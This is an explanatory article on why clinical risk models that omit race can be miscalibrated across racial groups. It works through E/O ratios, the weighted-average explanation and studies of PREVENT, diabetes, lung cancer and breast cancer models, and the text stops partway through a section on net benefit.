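# Why a clinical risk model that omits race can still be miscalibrated across racial groups, and whether to correct it

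## What does it mean for a risk model to be miscalibrated for a racial group?

A clinical prediction model is a formula or computer program that uses facts about a patient to estimate something about that patient's health. A risk model is the common kind that estimates the probability that a patient has a disease now, or will have an event such as a stroke within a stated period. Doctors use risk models to help decide whom to screen, treat or refer. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance in Clinical Risk* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) cites an estimate that 65% of US hospitals were using tools built on prediction models in 2023.

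Many risk models are regression equations. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) use one as a teaching example in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*. The model estimates a patient's chance of dying within 30 days of a heart attack from eight facts, including age, sex, blood pressure and pulse. Each fact adds to or subtracts from a total, which a fixed formula converts into a probability. Low blood pressure adds 1.39 to the total, which multiplies the odds of death by about four. Machine-learning models are more flexible than a regression equation, but they also estimate risk from patient characteristics.

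A model is race-aware if race or ethnicity is one of its inputs, and race-unaware otherwise. The American Heart Association developed the race-unaware PREVENT equations in 2023 to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease over ten years. They replaced equations that used race. The basic version uses age, sex, cholesterol, blood pressure, kidney function, diabetes, smoking, and whether the patient already takes drugs for blood pressure or cholesterol (Au, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *PREVENT Equation Performance in Asian and Native Hawaiian and Other Pacific Islander*).

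Doctors decide how to act on a predicted risk by comparing it with a decision threshold, the level above which a guideline recommends screening or treatment. In *Top Take-Home Messages for Clinicians*, Khan and Eaton summarize how the 2026 US cholesterol guideline applies PREVENT's ten-year risk of heart attack and stroke. Below 3%, most patients get lifestyle advice. From 3% to just under 5%, doctor and patient consider a statin. At 5% the guideline recommends starting one, and at 10% it recommends a high-intensity statin.

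Choosing a treatment threshold means weighing unnecessary treatment against missed disease. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of surgery for ovarian tumors. A threshold of 10% for advanced surgery means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for every one on a malignant tumor, and a threshold of 5% means accepting up to 19. These ratios hold only if the predicted risks are accurate. If only 5% of tumors with a predicted risk of 10% are malignant, surgeons who think they are accepting nine unnecessary operations per cancer are performing 19 among those patients.

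### Calibration, overall and within groups

Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed event rates. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a practical test. If a model predicts a 10% risk for each patient in a set, about one in ten of them should have the event. In symbols, E[Y | ŝ = s] = s for every risk s, where ŝ is the predicted risk and Y is 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it does not. The test requires a set of patients because a single patient either has the event or does not. Calibration therefore depends on which patients are in the set, and a model that is well calibrated for one set can be miscalibrated for another.

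A risk model is miscalibrated for a racial group if its predicted risks don't match the observed event rates in that group. Among Black patients with a predicted risk of 10%, for example, about 10% should have the event, and the same should hold for every other group. A model can be calibrated overall and still be miscalibrated within groups. Suppose it predicts 100 events in each of two equally large groups, but 125 occur in the first and 75 in the second. The predicted total of 200 is correct, but the model underestimates average risk in the first group and overestimates it in the second.

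Two numbers summarize most miscalibration. The expected-to-observed ratio (E/O) is the mean predicted risk divided by the event rate, the share of the group who have the event. The model underestimates the group's risk if the ratio is below 1 and overestimates it if the ratio is above 1. The calibration slope measures how much observed risk rises as predicted risk rises. The table below uses invented figures for four groups of 1,000 patients. The model gives 500 patients in each group a risk of 5% and the other 500 a risk of 20%, so it predicts 25 + 100 = 125 events in each group.

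| Group | Events among the 500 at 5% | Events among the 500 at 20% | Expected | Observed | E/O | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25 (5%) | 100 (20%) | 125 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.0 |
| B | 40 (8%) | 145 (29%) | 125 | 185 | 0.68 | 1.0 |
| C | 50 (10%) | 75 (15%) | 125 | 125 | 1.00 | 0.3 |
| D | 10 (2%) | 115 (23%) | 125 | 125 | 1.00 | 1.7 |

The model is well calibrated for group A. For group B, its predictions are about a third too low at both levels of risk. Groups C and D have an E/O of 1, but their predictions are still inaccurate. In group C, the predictions are too spread out. Patients with predicted risks of 5% and 20% had actual risks of 10% and 15%. In group D, the predictions are too close together.

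Statisticians usually estimate the slope by regression on the log-odds scale. With only two levels of predicted risk, the slope is the difference in observed log-odds divided by the difference in predicted log-odds. The predicted risks of 5% and 20% differ by 1.56 in log-odds. In group C, the observed risks of 10% and 15% differ by 0.46, so the slope is 0.46 / 1.56, or about 0.3.

Real models show both patterns. When Riley and colleagues applied their heart-attack model to 38,642 new patients, the E/O was 0.99 but the slope was 0.72, because the model overestimated the higher risks. A breast cancer recurrence model they used had a respectable slope of 1.10 but an E/O of 0.79. (They report the inverse ratio, observed over expected.) They also advise plotting the whole curve of observed against predicted risk and, ideally, repeating the checks in key subgroups such as ethnic groups.

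Van Calster and colleagues judge it practically unachievable for a model to be right for every combination of patient characteristics, so almost any model will be off for some patients. The important questions are how far off it is and for whom. Treatment can also distort the comparison between predicted and observed events. If doctors give an effective drug to the patients a model flags, some of the predicted events never happen, and the model appears to overestimate risk. Neher and Wolfson deal with this by estimating what would have happened without the treatment, which requires further assumptions. An ordinary E/O makes no such correction.

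### Good ranking does not imply good calibration

In statistics, discrimination is a model's ability to give higher risks to patients who have the event than to patients who do not. The term does not refer to treating races unequally. The usual measure is the c statistic, also called the AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the event has a higher predicted risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

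The c statistic depends only on the order of the predictions. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every risk from their ovarian cancer model by 100 would leave the c statistic unchanged, but even a woman at extremely high risk would then have a predicted risk below the threshold for advanced surgery.

Van Calster and colleagues describe a less extreme case, in which other researchers had tested two British models of cardiovascular risk on two million patients. The NICE Framingham model ranked patients very slightly better than QRISK2, with an AUC of 0.776 compared with 0.771, but it overestimated risk, while QRISK2 was well calibrated. At the traditional 20% threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

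The same thing happens across racial groups. Au and colleagues tested PREVENT on 542,848 members of a large health system in Southern California, following them for up to ten years. For cardiovascular disease as a whole, the basic version ranked patients about equally well in each group, with c statistics of 0.764 for White adults, 0.773 for Asian adults and 0.757 for Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander adults. But it underestimated risk for White adults (E/O ratio 0.84) and Native Hawaiian and other Pacific Islander adults (0.86), and overestimated it for Asian adults (1.18). The c statistics don't show these errors because they measure only ranking.

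The statin thresholds are based on the risk of heart attack and stroke, for which the E/O among Asian adults was 1.27. If the model overestimated risk by the same proportion at every level, a predicted risk of 5% would correspond to a real risk of about 3.9%, which falls in the "consider a statin" band.

The exact ratios call for some caution because all the patients had insurance with a single health system and about 30% had no record of smoking status. The researchers counted patients without a record as nonsmokers, which probably lowered the predicted risks. The differences between groups are better evidence than the ratio for any one group.

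### Unequal predictions and inaccurate predictions

Reports of racial differences in risk models often conflate differences in average predictions between groups with differences between a group's predictions and its actual outcomes. Demographic parity concerns only the first kind of difference, and calibration within groups concerns only the second. Demographic parity holds when every group has the same average (or distribution) of predicted risks or, for decisions, when the same share of every group is selected.

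A model can satisfy parity and still be miscalibrated for one group. In the table above, groups A and B received identical predictions, half at 5% and half at 20%, for an average of 12.5%. The event rate was 12.5% in A but 18.5% in B, so the model underestimated risk for B.

A model can be calibrated for each racial group and still recommend screening at different rates across groups. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (Chohlas-Wood, Coots and colleagues, 2023) used US health survey data to build a model of diabetes risk from age, body mass index, and race or ethnicity. The model's predictions tracked the actual rates of diabetes in each group. At a screening threshold of 1.5%, it recommended screening for 76% of White patients, 88% of Black patients, 90% of Hispanic patients and 93% of Asian patients.

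In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) examined a lung cancer model with a 2% screening threshold. The share of each group above the threshold was 74% for Black people, 62% for White people, 36% for Hispanic people and 35% for Asian people. The researchers attribute these gaps mainly to differences in the distribution of risk across groups. When event rates differ in this way, parity (equal shares above the threshold) tends to conflict with calibration.

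Checking for parity requires only the predictions, but checking calibration also requires knowing who later had the event. Comparing screening rates between groups therefore cannot prove whether a model is accurate.

### What race records in medical data

The US National Academies, which advise the country on science and medicine, define race in *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) as a sociopolitical construct that people devised to describe and rank one another, and that varies with time, place and politics. Ethnicity, also a social category, refers to shared national or regional background, culture and experience. In US data, both usually follow a short official list from the Office of Management and Budget, a federal agency, which says the categories are not meant to be biological or genetic. Until 2024, the standard form had separate questions for race and Hispanic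 ethnicity, but it now combines them.

Patients typically report the race and ethnicity in their medical records themselves, as they did in the California study. About a quarter of the Asian adults in that study did not specify an ethnic group.

Race is a poor guide to a person's genes because human genetic variation is continuous and overlaps across racial categories. The National Academies give the example of sickle cell trait, which Americans tend to think of as "Black". The trait protects against malaria, so its distribution around the world follows that of the disease, and people of various racial categories carry it.

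Race is imperfectly correlated with how people live and how others treat them. Income, discrimination, access to care and exposure to harmful substances differ between racial groups in the United States, and all of them affect health. Coots and colleagues report that researchers regard race in lung cancer models as a surrogate for factors such as access to health care and exposure to carcinogens. On this view, race can help predict risk without causing the disease, because it stands in for unmeasured causes.

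Race is a crude proxy because one category can cover very different groups. In the California study, the expected-to-observed (E/O) ratio was 1.18 for Asian adults overall, but it ranged from 1.04 for Southeast Asian adults other than Vietnamese to 1.39 for Korean adults. Au and colleagues also cite median household incomes of about $44,000 a year for Burmese Americans and $119,000 for Indian Americans, two groups that would both be recorded as Asian.

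### The puzzle

Developers have removed race from several prominent US models, including PREVENT, largely because critics argue that using it presents race as biological and worsens unequal care. A model without race predicts the same risk for two patients with the same inputs, but its average predictions still differ between racial groups because the remaining inputs differ. In the California study, 17% of Pacific Islander adults had diabetes, compared with 13% of Asian adults and 9% of White adults, and diabetes raises predicted risk regardless of the patient's race.

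Removing race can also make a model's predictions worse. When Chohlas-Wood and colleagues omitted race and ethnicity from their diabetes model, it underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. For a hypothetical 30-year-old Asian patient with a body mass index of 21.5, the model predicts a risk of 1.15%. This is below the 1.5% screening threshold, so the patient is not screened, but the actual rate of diabetes among Asian patients with that prediction is close to 2%. For a 40-year-old White patient with a body mass index of 20.5, the model predicts a risk of 1.9%, so the patient is screened. The actual rate is 1.3%, and at that rate the test is not expected to be worth its costs.

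This also happens outside medicine. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (2025) describes a loan default model that did not use race or gender as inputs and tended to underestimate the risk of default among Black borrowers. Adding gender and estimates of each borrower's race barely improved how well the model ranked borrowers by risk (the AUC rose from 0.665 to 0.667). The paper calls miscalibration in such models "not unexpected", but also not inevitable.

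Each model therefore needs to be checked for miscalibration by racial group, but developers do not always do this. After criticism of a calculator that estimates a woman's chance of a vaginal birth after a cesarean, its developers produced a version without race. The new version's overall accuracy was comparable to the old one's, but according to Coots and colleagues, the developers did not report its accuracy for each racial and ethnic group.

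## How can a model that never sees race be wrong in opposite directions for different groups?

The race-unaware diabetes model that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues built underestimated risk for Asian, Black and Hispanic patients and overestimated it for White patients. Its only inputs were age and body mass index, so it gave the same prediction to an Asian patient and a White patient who matched on both. If their real risks differ, a well-fitted model predicts the average, which is too low for the patients at higher risk and too high for the others.

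### The prediction is a weighted average

Let x be one set of inputs, such as age 50 and a body mass index of 27, and suppose the population consists of two groups, A and B.

- r_A(x) and r_B(x) are the event rates among members of A and members of B who have inputs x.
- P(A|x) and P(B|x) are the two groups' shares of all patients with inputs x. They add up to 1.

Developers fit a model by choosing the predictions with the smallest average error in the training data. A race-unaware model can give only one prediction to all patients with inputs x. Under the usual measures of error, the best choice is the event rate among all of them, R(x). Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, express this as an average of the groups' event rates, weighted by their shares:

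R(x) = P(A|x) r_A(x) + P(B|x) r_B(x)

The error for group B is the prediction minus B's actual event rate. Since P(B|x) = 1 − P(A|x), it simplifies to:

R(x) − r_B(x) = −P(A|x) (r_B(x) − r_A(x))

The same step for group A gives:

R(x) − r_A(x) = P(B|x) (r_B(x) − r_A(x))

Both errors contain the same difference in risk, r_B(x) − r_A(x), but with opposite signs. If members of B have a higher risk than members of A with the same inputs, the model underestimates B's risk and overestimates A's.

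The size of each group's error depends on the other group's share of patients with the same inputs, which may be quite different from its share of the population. If A makes up 80% of the patients with inputs x, the error per person is four times as large in B as in A. But B has only a quarter as many people, so the two errors amount to the same number of events and cancel in the total. This is how a model can be calibrated overall and wrong for both groups.

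With more than two groups, R(x) is the average over all of them, and the model underestimates risk for every group whose event rate at x is above that average. A larger training set or a more flexible algorithm does not solve the problem, because it only brings the predictions closer to R(x), which is the wrong number for each group.

### A worked example

The table below uses invented figures for 1,200 members of group A and 600 of group B. The model has two possible sets of inputs, low-risk and high-risk. Among the 1,000 patients with low-risk inputs, 32 members of A and 16 of B have the event, so the model predicts 4.8% for all 1,000. Among the 800 with high-risk inputs, 40 members of A and 80 of B have the event, so it predicts 15% for all 800.

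| Inputs | Group | Patients | Actual risk | Predicted risk | Error (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-risk | A | 800 | 4% | 4.8% | +0.8 |
| Low-risk | B | 200 | 8% | 4.8% | −3.2 |
| High-risk | A | 400 | 10% | 15% | +5.0 |
| High-risk | B | 400 | 20% | 15% | −5.0 |

Among patients with low-risk inputs, group A is four times as large as group B, and the model's error for B is four times as large as its error for A. Among patients with high-risk inputs, the two groups are the same size and the model's errors for them are equally large.

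The mean prediction is 8.2% for A and 11.6% for B, but the observed event rates are 6% and 16%. The expected-to-observed ratio (E/O) is therefore 1.37 for A and 0.73 for B. Overall, the model predicts 168 events and 168 occur, so the E/O is 1.00.

The model predicts a higher average risk for B without using group membership, because two-thirds of B have high-risk inputs and only one-third of A do. But the predicted gap is 3.4 percentage points, and the true gap is 10. The other 6.6 points come from differences in risk between A and B patients with the same inputs. So a race-unaware model can predict a higher average risk for a group and still underestimate that group's risk.

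These errors barely change some measures of overall accuracy. *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning* (Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt, 2018) shows how much omitting the group adds to a model's mean squared error. With two groups, the extra error is P(A|x) P(B|x) (r_B(x) − r_A(x))², averaged over all patients. In the example, this is 0.00125. A model that gave all four sets of patients their exact risk would still have a mean squared error of 0.0808, because nobody can tell which individuals will have the event. Omitting the group therefore raises the error by only 1.6%. The c statistic falls more noticeably, from 0.69 to 0.65.

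Liu and colleagues also prove an upper limit on a group's average calibration error. For squared error, the limit is twice the square root of the ratio of the extra error to the group's share of the population. For B, which is a third of the population, the limit is 12 percentage points, and the actual average calibration error is 4.4. For a group that made up 5% of the population, the same extra error would allow an average calibration error of up to 32 points, so good overall accuracy is weak evidence that a model is well calibrated for a small group.

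### The pattern in real data

In *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023) fitted a race-unaware model of diabetes risk to the same survey that Chohlas-Wood and colleagues used. Among all people with a predicted risk of 1%, about 1% had diabetes, but among Asian people with that prediction, about 2% did. The model overestimated the risk for White people with the same prediction, though by a smaller amount, as the formula implies for the largest group.

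The direction of a group's error depends on the disease. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) derived race-unaware predictions for lung cancer, breast cancer and cardiovascular disease by averaging the predictions of race-aware models, with the weights in the formula above. The averaged predictions overestimated Asian people's risk of lung cancer and breast cancer, whereas the diabetes model underestimated their risk of diabetes. For Black people, the averaged predictions underestimated the risk of lung cancer and cardiovascular disease. For White people, the majority, the predictions hardly changed. These results illustrate the formula but don't test it, because the researchers assumed that the race-aware models were correct and applied the formula to them. The diabetes model is better evidence because the researchers fitted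 it directly to data.

Licoppe, An and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions*, used records of 376,211 visits to a Boston emergency department. They trained a neural network twice, with and without race as an input, to predict whether the hospital would admit each patient. Adding race raised the average prediction by 1.9 percentage points for White patients (58.5% of visits). It lowered the average by 3.1 points for Black patients (22.4%) and by 5.0 points for Hispanic patients (8.3%).

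The researchers then randomly duplicated visits from the smaller groups until all five racial categories were the same size, and retrained both versions. White patients now made up a fifth of the data, so according to the formula, the race-unaware predictions should have moved away from the White admission rate and toward the rates of the other groups. Consistent with this, the effect of adding race grew to 3.2 points for White patients and shrank to −1.5 for Black patients and −3.0 for Hispanic patients. The outcome here was a hospital's decision to admit a patient, which may differ from whether the patient needed admission.

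### When leaving out race does no harm

Each group's error is the other group's share multiplied by the difference in risk, so it disappears if either of these is zero.

The difference in risk is zero if the groups' event rates differ only because their inputs differ. Suppose that in the worked example both groups had a 4.8% risk with low-risk inputs and a 15% risk with high-risk inputs. Their event rates would then be 8.2% and 11.6%, as the model predicts, and a patient's group would add no information beyond the inputs.

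Some real models seem to come close to this. Davis, Dorn and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging algorithmic bias*, trained race-unaware models to predict complications within 30 days of surgery at US veterans' hospitals. The inputs included the type of operation, chronic diseases, vital signs and past use of care. For unplanned readmission, the observed-to-expected ratio differed by only 0.003 between Black and White patients (95% confidence interval −0.078 to 0.079). The researchers found no clear racial gap for deaths or pneumonia either, but those estimates were much less precise.

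Whether omitting race is harmless also depends on the outcome being predicted. Liu and colleagues used census data to predict which of 48,842 people earned more than $50,000 a year. Removing the group variable made calibration only slightly worse, and the groups' confidence intervals still overlapped at every level of predicted probability. Pfohl and colleagues used a more recent census survey and found that adding race improved income predictions only a little. When they used the same survey to predict who had public health insurance, adding race improved predictions for nearly every racial group, but the miscalibration was small in both tasks.

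The other group's share is zero if the inputs reveal group membership. If everyone with inputs x belongs to B, then R(x) equals r_B(x), and the model is correct for B even though B's risk differs from A's. In simulations by Pfohl and colleagues, omitting the group made no difference to calibration when the groups' inputs barely overlapped, whatever the reason for the difference in risk. Such a model omits race, but its other inputs identify it. Age, blood pressure and cholesterol overlap heavily between racial groups, so they reveal little about a patient's race. An input that is correlated with race without revealing it removes part of the error, because it makes the patients who share a prediction more alike.

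A model can also be calibrated within groups because its errors cancel. Calibration depends on the average outcome among patients with the same predicted risk, and those patients can have different inputs. Suppose a model predicts 10% for both young smokers and older nonsmokers. Among the young smokers, the actual risk is 8% in group A and 12% in group B. Among the older nonsmokers, it is 12% in A and 8% in B. If all four sets of patients are equally large, 10% of each group have the event, so the model is calibrated for both groups even though it underestimates the risk of young smokers in B.

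Van Calster and colleagues call a model strongly calibrated if it is correct for every combination of its inputs. This model meets that standard because young smokers and older nonsmokers each have a 10% risk when both racial groups are counted together. Its errors appear only when each set of patients is split by race. Errors in opposite directions can cancel within a racial group, so its calibration figures can look right even when the predictions are wrong for some of its members. Such errors are also hard to find. *Is this model reliable for everyone?* (2023) notes that stronger guarantees typically require tens or even hundreds of thousands of observations, which many studies do not have.

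### Why patients with the same inputs can differ in risk

Unmeasured causes are the most obvious explanation. If a model omits a risk factor that is more common in one group, that group's risk will be higher than the model's inputs suggest. *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models*, a study of lung cancer screening, notes that such causes can be hard to assess in a clinic. Manski (2021), in *Patient-centered appraisal of race-free clinical risk assessment*, compares race to a family history of breast cancer. Family history predicts risk partly because relatives share genes and partly because they live in similar environments, and doctors can use it without knowing how much each contributes. Manski adds that if doctors knew patients' DNA and could observe their environments, race might become irrelevant to the prediction.

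It is hard to guess which missing variables matter. In their diabetes study, Coots and colleagues also tested a race-unaware model with more inputs, including waist circumference, family history, income, health insurance and food security. The miscalibration persisted, so those variables, at least as the survey measured them, do not fully explain the gap.

An input can also have a different effect in different groups. Suppose a risk factor raises risk from 4% to 12% in group A but only from 4% to 8% in group B, and equal numbers of people in each group have it. A model that omits race predicts 4% without the factor and 10% with it. This is correct for people without the factor, but among those with it, the model underestimates risk in A and overestimates it in B. Adding a single race term that lowers every prediction for B would make the predictions too low for members of B without the factor.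 The model would need to let the factor's effect vary by group.

Diagnostic models pose another problem because they often use inputs that the disease causes, such as symptoms. Suppose a set of symptoms is five times as common in people with a disease as in people without it, in both groups. If the disease affects 2% of A and 4% of B, Bayes' rule gives a patient with these symptoms a 9% chance of having it in A and a 17% chance in B. Pfohl and colleagues call this label shift. Group membership still helps predict risk even though the disease looks the same in both groups. If the disease produces different symptoms in different groups, the same symptoms can imply different risks even when the disease is equally common in both.

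Inputs may be recorded less reliably for one group. Suppose 20% of patients in each of two groups, A and B, have a family history of a disease, which raises their risk from 4% to 10%. Doctors record every family history in A but only half of those in B (a later section describes a measured example). In A, patients with no recorded history have a 4% risk. In B, one in nine patients with no recorded history has one, so their average risk is 4.7%. Patients with no recorded history therefore have different risks in the two groups, even though family history has the same relationship to the disease in both. Licoppe and colleagues warn that inconsistent documentation can cause such differences in emergency records.

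All these explanations assume a well-fitted model. A model that is too simple, or that is trained on few members of a group, makes additional errors that adding race as an input may not fix. In an income prediction task, Pfohl and colleagues found that adding race did not correct miscalibration for the "Other" racial category, but fitting a separate model for each group reduced it. They suggest that the category's small size may explain this.

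Each of these causes can produce the same difference between r_A(x) and r_B(x), so calibration figures cannot show which one is responsible. Telling them apart requires better measurements, or outside knowledge of how the disease and the records work.

### Ageing models and small samples

Risk models also become less accurate as medicine changes. If a new treatment prevents a quarter of all events, an old model will overestimate risk for everyone. This tends to push all groups' E/O ratios in the same direction, and it affects race-aware models too. *Novel therapies improve prognosis of IgAN* tested a tool that predicts the course of the kidney disease IgA nephropathy. New drugs had come into use, and the tool overestimated risk for patients at intermediate and higher predicted risk, whether or not race was an input.

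The surgical models of Davis and colleagues drifted similarly. Between 2014 and 2023, calibration worsened in all three models, but the calibration gap between Black and White patients stayed generally stable, although it widened in 2023 for readmission and pneumonia. Repeated recalibration on recent data from the whole population corrected the drift in both groups. But drift can affect groups unequally, as it did when the pneumonia model's calibration worsened for men and stayed stable for women.

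As a model ages, falling event rates can also hide an error that comes from omitting race. If events in the worked example fell by a quarter in both groups, the E/O would rise from 1.37 to 1.82 for A and from 0.73 to 0.97 for B. The model's predictions would then look almost perfect for B and far too high for A. But the ratio between the two figures would still be about 1.9, so comparing the groups would reveal the error even though B's figure alone would not. Recalibrating the model on the whole population would bring back the underestimate for B.

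Chance can also make a model appear miscalibrated, especially in small groups. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* illustrates this with a simulation of a covid-19 model whose predictions were correct by construction. In random samples of 100 patients, the calibration curves varied so much that the model could appear miscalibrated.

Whittle, Ensor and colleagues (2025), in *Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models*, give a formula for the number of patients required:

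N = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

Here φ is the event rate and SE is the standard error of the logarithm of the observed-to-expected ratio. The standard error is the same for E/O, since inverting a ratio only changes the sign of its logarithm. In the worked example, B has 600 members and an event rate of 16%, which gives a 95% confidence interval for E/O of 0.60 to 0.87, so chance is unlikely to explain the underprediction. With only 60 members and the same rates, the interval would run from 0.41 to 1.29, and the model could well be correct for B. Rare events require far larger samples. At an event rate of 5%, estimating E/O to within about 10% takes 7,600 members of the group.

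Some calibration measures make a smaller group look worse on average, even when predictions are equally accurate for both groups. Petersen, Ganz and colleagues (2023) point out in *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* that standard estimates of calibration error depend on sample size. These measures typically sort patients into bins by predicted risk and average the size of the errors across bins, ignoring their signs. Random errors in opposite directions therefore add up instead of canceling, and a smaller group has more random error.

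## What happened when researchers fitted the same model with and without race?

Researchers can measure what race contributes to a risk model most directly by fitting the model twice to the same patients, once with race and once without. The other inputs stay the same, so any systematic difference between the two versions comes from race. Researchers have done this for diabetes, hospital admission and several cancers. Omitting race usually made calibration worse for minority groups, but adding it did not always lead to better decisions.

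### A lung cancer screening model

In *Methods for Using Race and Ethnicity in Prediction Models for Lung Cancer*, Landy, Gomez and colleagues (2023) tested a model that estimates how many days of life a current or former smoker would gain from three annual CT scans. One part of the model estimates the risk of dying of lung cancer within five years, and the other estimates the risk of dying of any cause. The second part matters because preventing a lung cancer death adds little life for someone who is likely to die soon of something else. A guideline from the American College of Chest Physicians considers people eligible for screening if they would gain at least 16.2 days.

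In the version with race, African Americans had an estimated rate of death from lung cancer 48% higher than White people with the same other inputs, and an estimated rate of death from any cause 22% higher. Both estimated rates were lower for Asian and Hispanic Americans than for White people. The researchers then refitted both parts of the model without race and compared the predictions with deaths among participants in a national health survey.

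| Group | Lung cancer deaths | E/O for lung cancer death, with race | Without race | E/O for death from any cause, with race | Without race |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African American | 98 | 1.03 | 0.72 | 1.03 | 0.90 |
| Asian American | 4 | 0.80 | 1.22 | 0.91 | 1.14 |
| Hispanic American | 31 | 0.85 | 1.25 | 0.96 | 1.08 |
| White | 534 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

Without race, the model underestimated African Americans' risk of lung cancer death by 28% (95% confidence interval for the ratio of expected to observed deaths, 0.52 to 1.00). The overestimates for Asian and Hispanic Americans are based on 4 and 31 lung cancer deaths, respectively, so chance could explain them. The ratios for death from any cause are much more precise, with an interval of 0.86 to 0.94 for African Americans, for example.

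The researchers then applied both versions to people aged 50 to 80 who had ever smoked, using survey data from 2015 to 2018. Removing race cut the number of eligible African Americans by 39%, or about 414,000 people nationally. It raised the number of eligible Hispanic Americans by 108% (234,000 people) and the number of eligible Asian Americans by 73% (68,000 people).

According to the race-aware version, the African Americans who lost eligibility would have gained an average of 18.5 days of life from screening, while the Hispanic and Asian Americans who became eligible would gain only 13.5 and 13.9 days. These estimates assume that the race-aware version is correct for everyone. It was well calibrated for African American and White people, but there were too few deaths among Hispanic and Asian Americans to be confident about its calibration for them.

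### Why the other coefficients barely moved

When an input is removed from a regression model, the remaining inputs can take over its effect only to the extent that they are correlated with it. In the lung cancer model, they took over very little of the effect of race. The hazard ratio for emphysema (how many times as high the death rate is in people who have it) was 1.74 both with and without race. The ratio for a family history of lung cancer went from 1.42 to 1.43 when race was removed. In the model of death from any cause, the ratio for diabetes went from 1.47 to 1.46.

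Smoking history, emphysema and the other inputs were not proxies for race, and 86% of the people in the data for the lung cancer part were White. The model refitted without race therefore predicts almost the same risk for an African American smoker as for a White smoker with the same history.

A calculation supports this. If removing race gave African Americans the White prediction, their E/O would fall from 1.03 to 0.70 (1.03 / 1.48). The actual figure was 0.72. The same calculation gives 1.23 for Hispanic Americans and 1.21 for Asian Americans, and the actual figures were 1.25 and 1.22.

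The calculation is less accurate for death from any cause. It gives 0.84 for African Americans, but the actual figure was 0.90. This is probably because such deaths are more common, so a 22% higher death rate produces a smaller difference in the share of people who die.

Comparing the two sets of coefficients would therefore not have revealed the problem. The AUC hardly fell when the researchers removed race, so it would not have revealed the problem either.

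### Counterfactual life expectancy

In this model, race affects an African American's eligibility for screening in two opposite ways. A higher risk of lung cancer death makes screening more valuable, but a lower life expectancy makes it less valuable. Landy and colleagues argue that the second effect can be unfair, because African Americans' lower life expectancy comes partly from worse access to care and from social and economic marginalization. Including this effect in the model could deny them screening because of past disadvantage.

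Their solution, counterfactual eligibility, keeps race in the model but changes how it affects life expectancy. It has three steps for each person who is not White:

1. Calculate the days gained from screening using the person's own race throughout.
2. Calculate them again, using the life expectancy of a White person with the same other inputs but keeping the person's own lung cancer risk.
3. Use the higher of the two results to decide eligibility.

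In a simplified example with invented figures, an African American smoker has a 2% risk of dying of lung cancer, screening prevents 20.4% of such deaths, and the smoker would live another 10 years if saved. The expected gain is 0.02 × 0.204 × 10 years, or about 15 days, which is below the threshold. If a White person with the same inputs would live another 12 years, the second calculation uses 12 years instead and gives about 18 days, so the smoker becomes eligible.

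In the survey data, this method raised the number of eligible African Americans by 13%, or about 138,000 people. Nobody lost eligibility, because the method always uses the higher result. Hispanic and Asian American eligibility did not change, since the model already gave these groups a higher life expectancy than White people with the same inputs.

The researchers also tried substituting White race in both parts of the model, which added no African Americans. In the example, this would cut the smoker's predicted lung cancer risk from 2% to about 1.35% and the expected gain to about 12 days. The substitution did add about 271,000 Hispanic and Asian Americans, who would gain an average of just under 14 days.

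Counterfactual eligibility involves a value judgment as well as a prediction. The African Americans it makes eligible would gain an average of 15.5 days according to the race-aware model, slightly less than the guideline requires for everyone else. The researchers accept this because the shortfall is small, and they warn against using the method where it would be large. The online version of the model now uses counterfactual eligibility.

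### Better calibration and mixed effects on decisions

Leaving out race and ethnicity produced even larger errors in a breast cancer model. The model predicts a woman's six-year risk of advanced breast cancer, which doctors use to decide how often to screen her and whether to add other kinds of imaging. *Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction model* (2025) reports an E/O of 1.00 for both Black and Asian women when the model included race and ethnicity. Without them, the E/O fell to 0.61 for Black women (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.70) and rose to 1.28 for Asian women (1.05 to 1.66).

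When the model included race, 75.3% of advanced cancers in Black women occurred in those it had classified as intermediate or high risk. Removing race lowered that share to 47.5%, but raised the share for Asian women from 6.1% to 16.7%. The model without race therefore identified more of the Asian women who developed advanced cancer, but it did so by overestimating the risk of Asian women in general.

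The diabetes study by Coots and colleagues and a study of colorectal cancer risk, *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, also found that models without race underestimated risk for Black people.

Similar errors appeared in Britain. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, modeled the five-year risk of type 2 diabetes in 477,558 members of UK Biobank, a research cohort. Only 2.1% were Asian and 1.6% Black. The model that omitted ethnicity underestimated risk for both groups.

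To see whether this mattered for decisions, the researchers used net benefit, which puts events correctly acted on and unnecessary interventions on one scale. The standard formula is:

Net benefit = (TP − FP × t / (1 − t)) / N

Here t is the decision threshold and N is the number of patients. TP (true positives) is the number of patients whose predicted risk is above the threshold and who have the event, and FP (false positives) is the number above it who do not. At the study's threshold of 15%, each unnecessary referral to a lifestyle program subtracts 0.15 / 0.85, or about 18%, of the value of a correct one.

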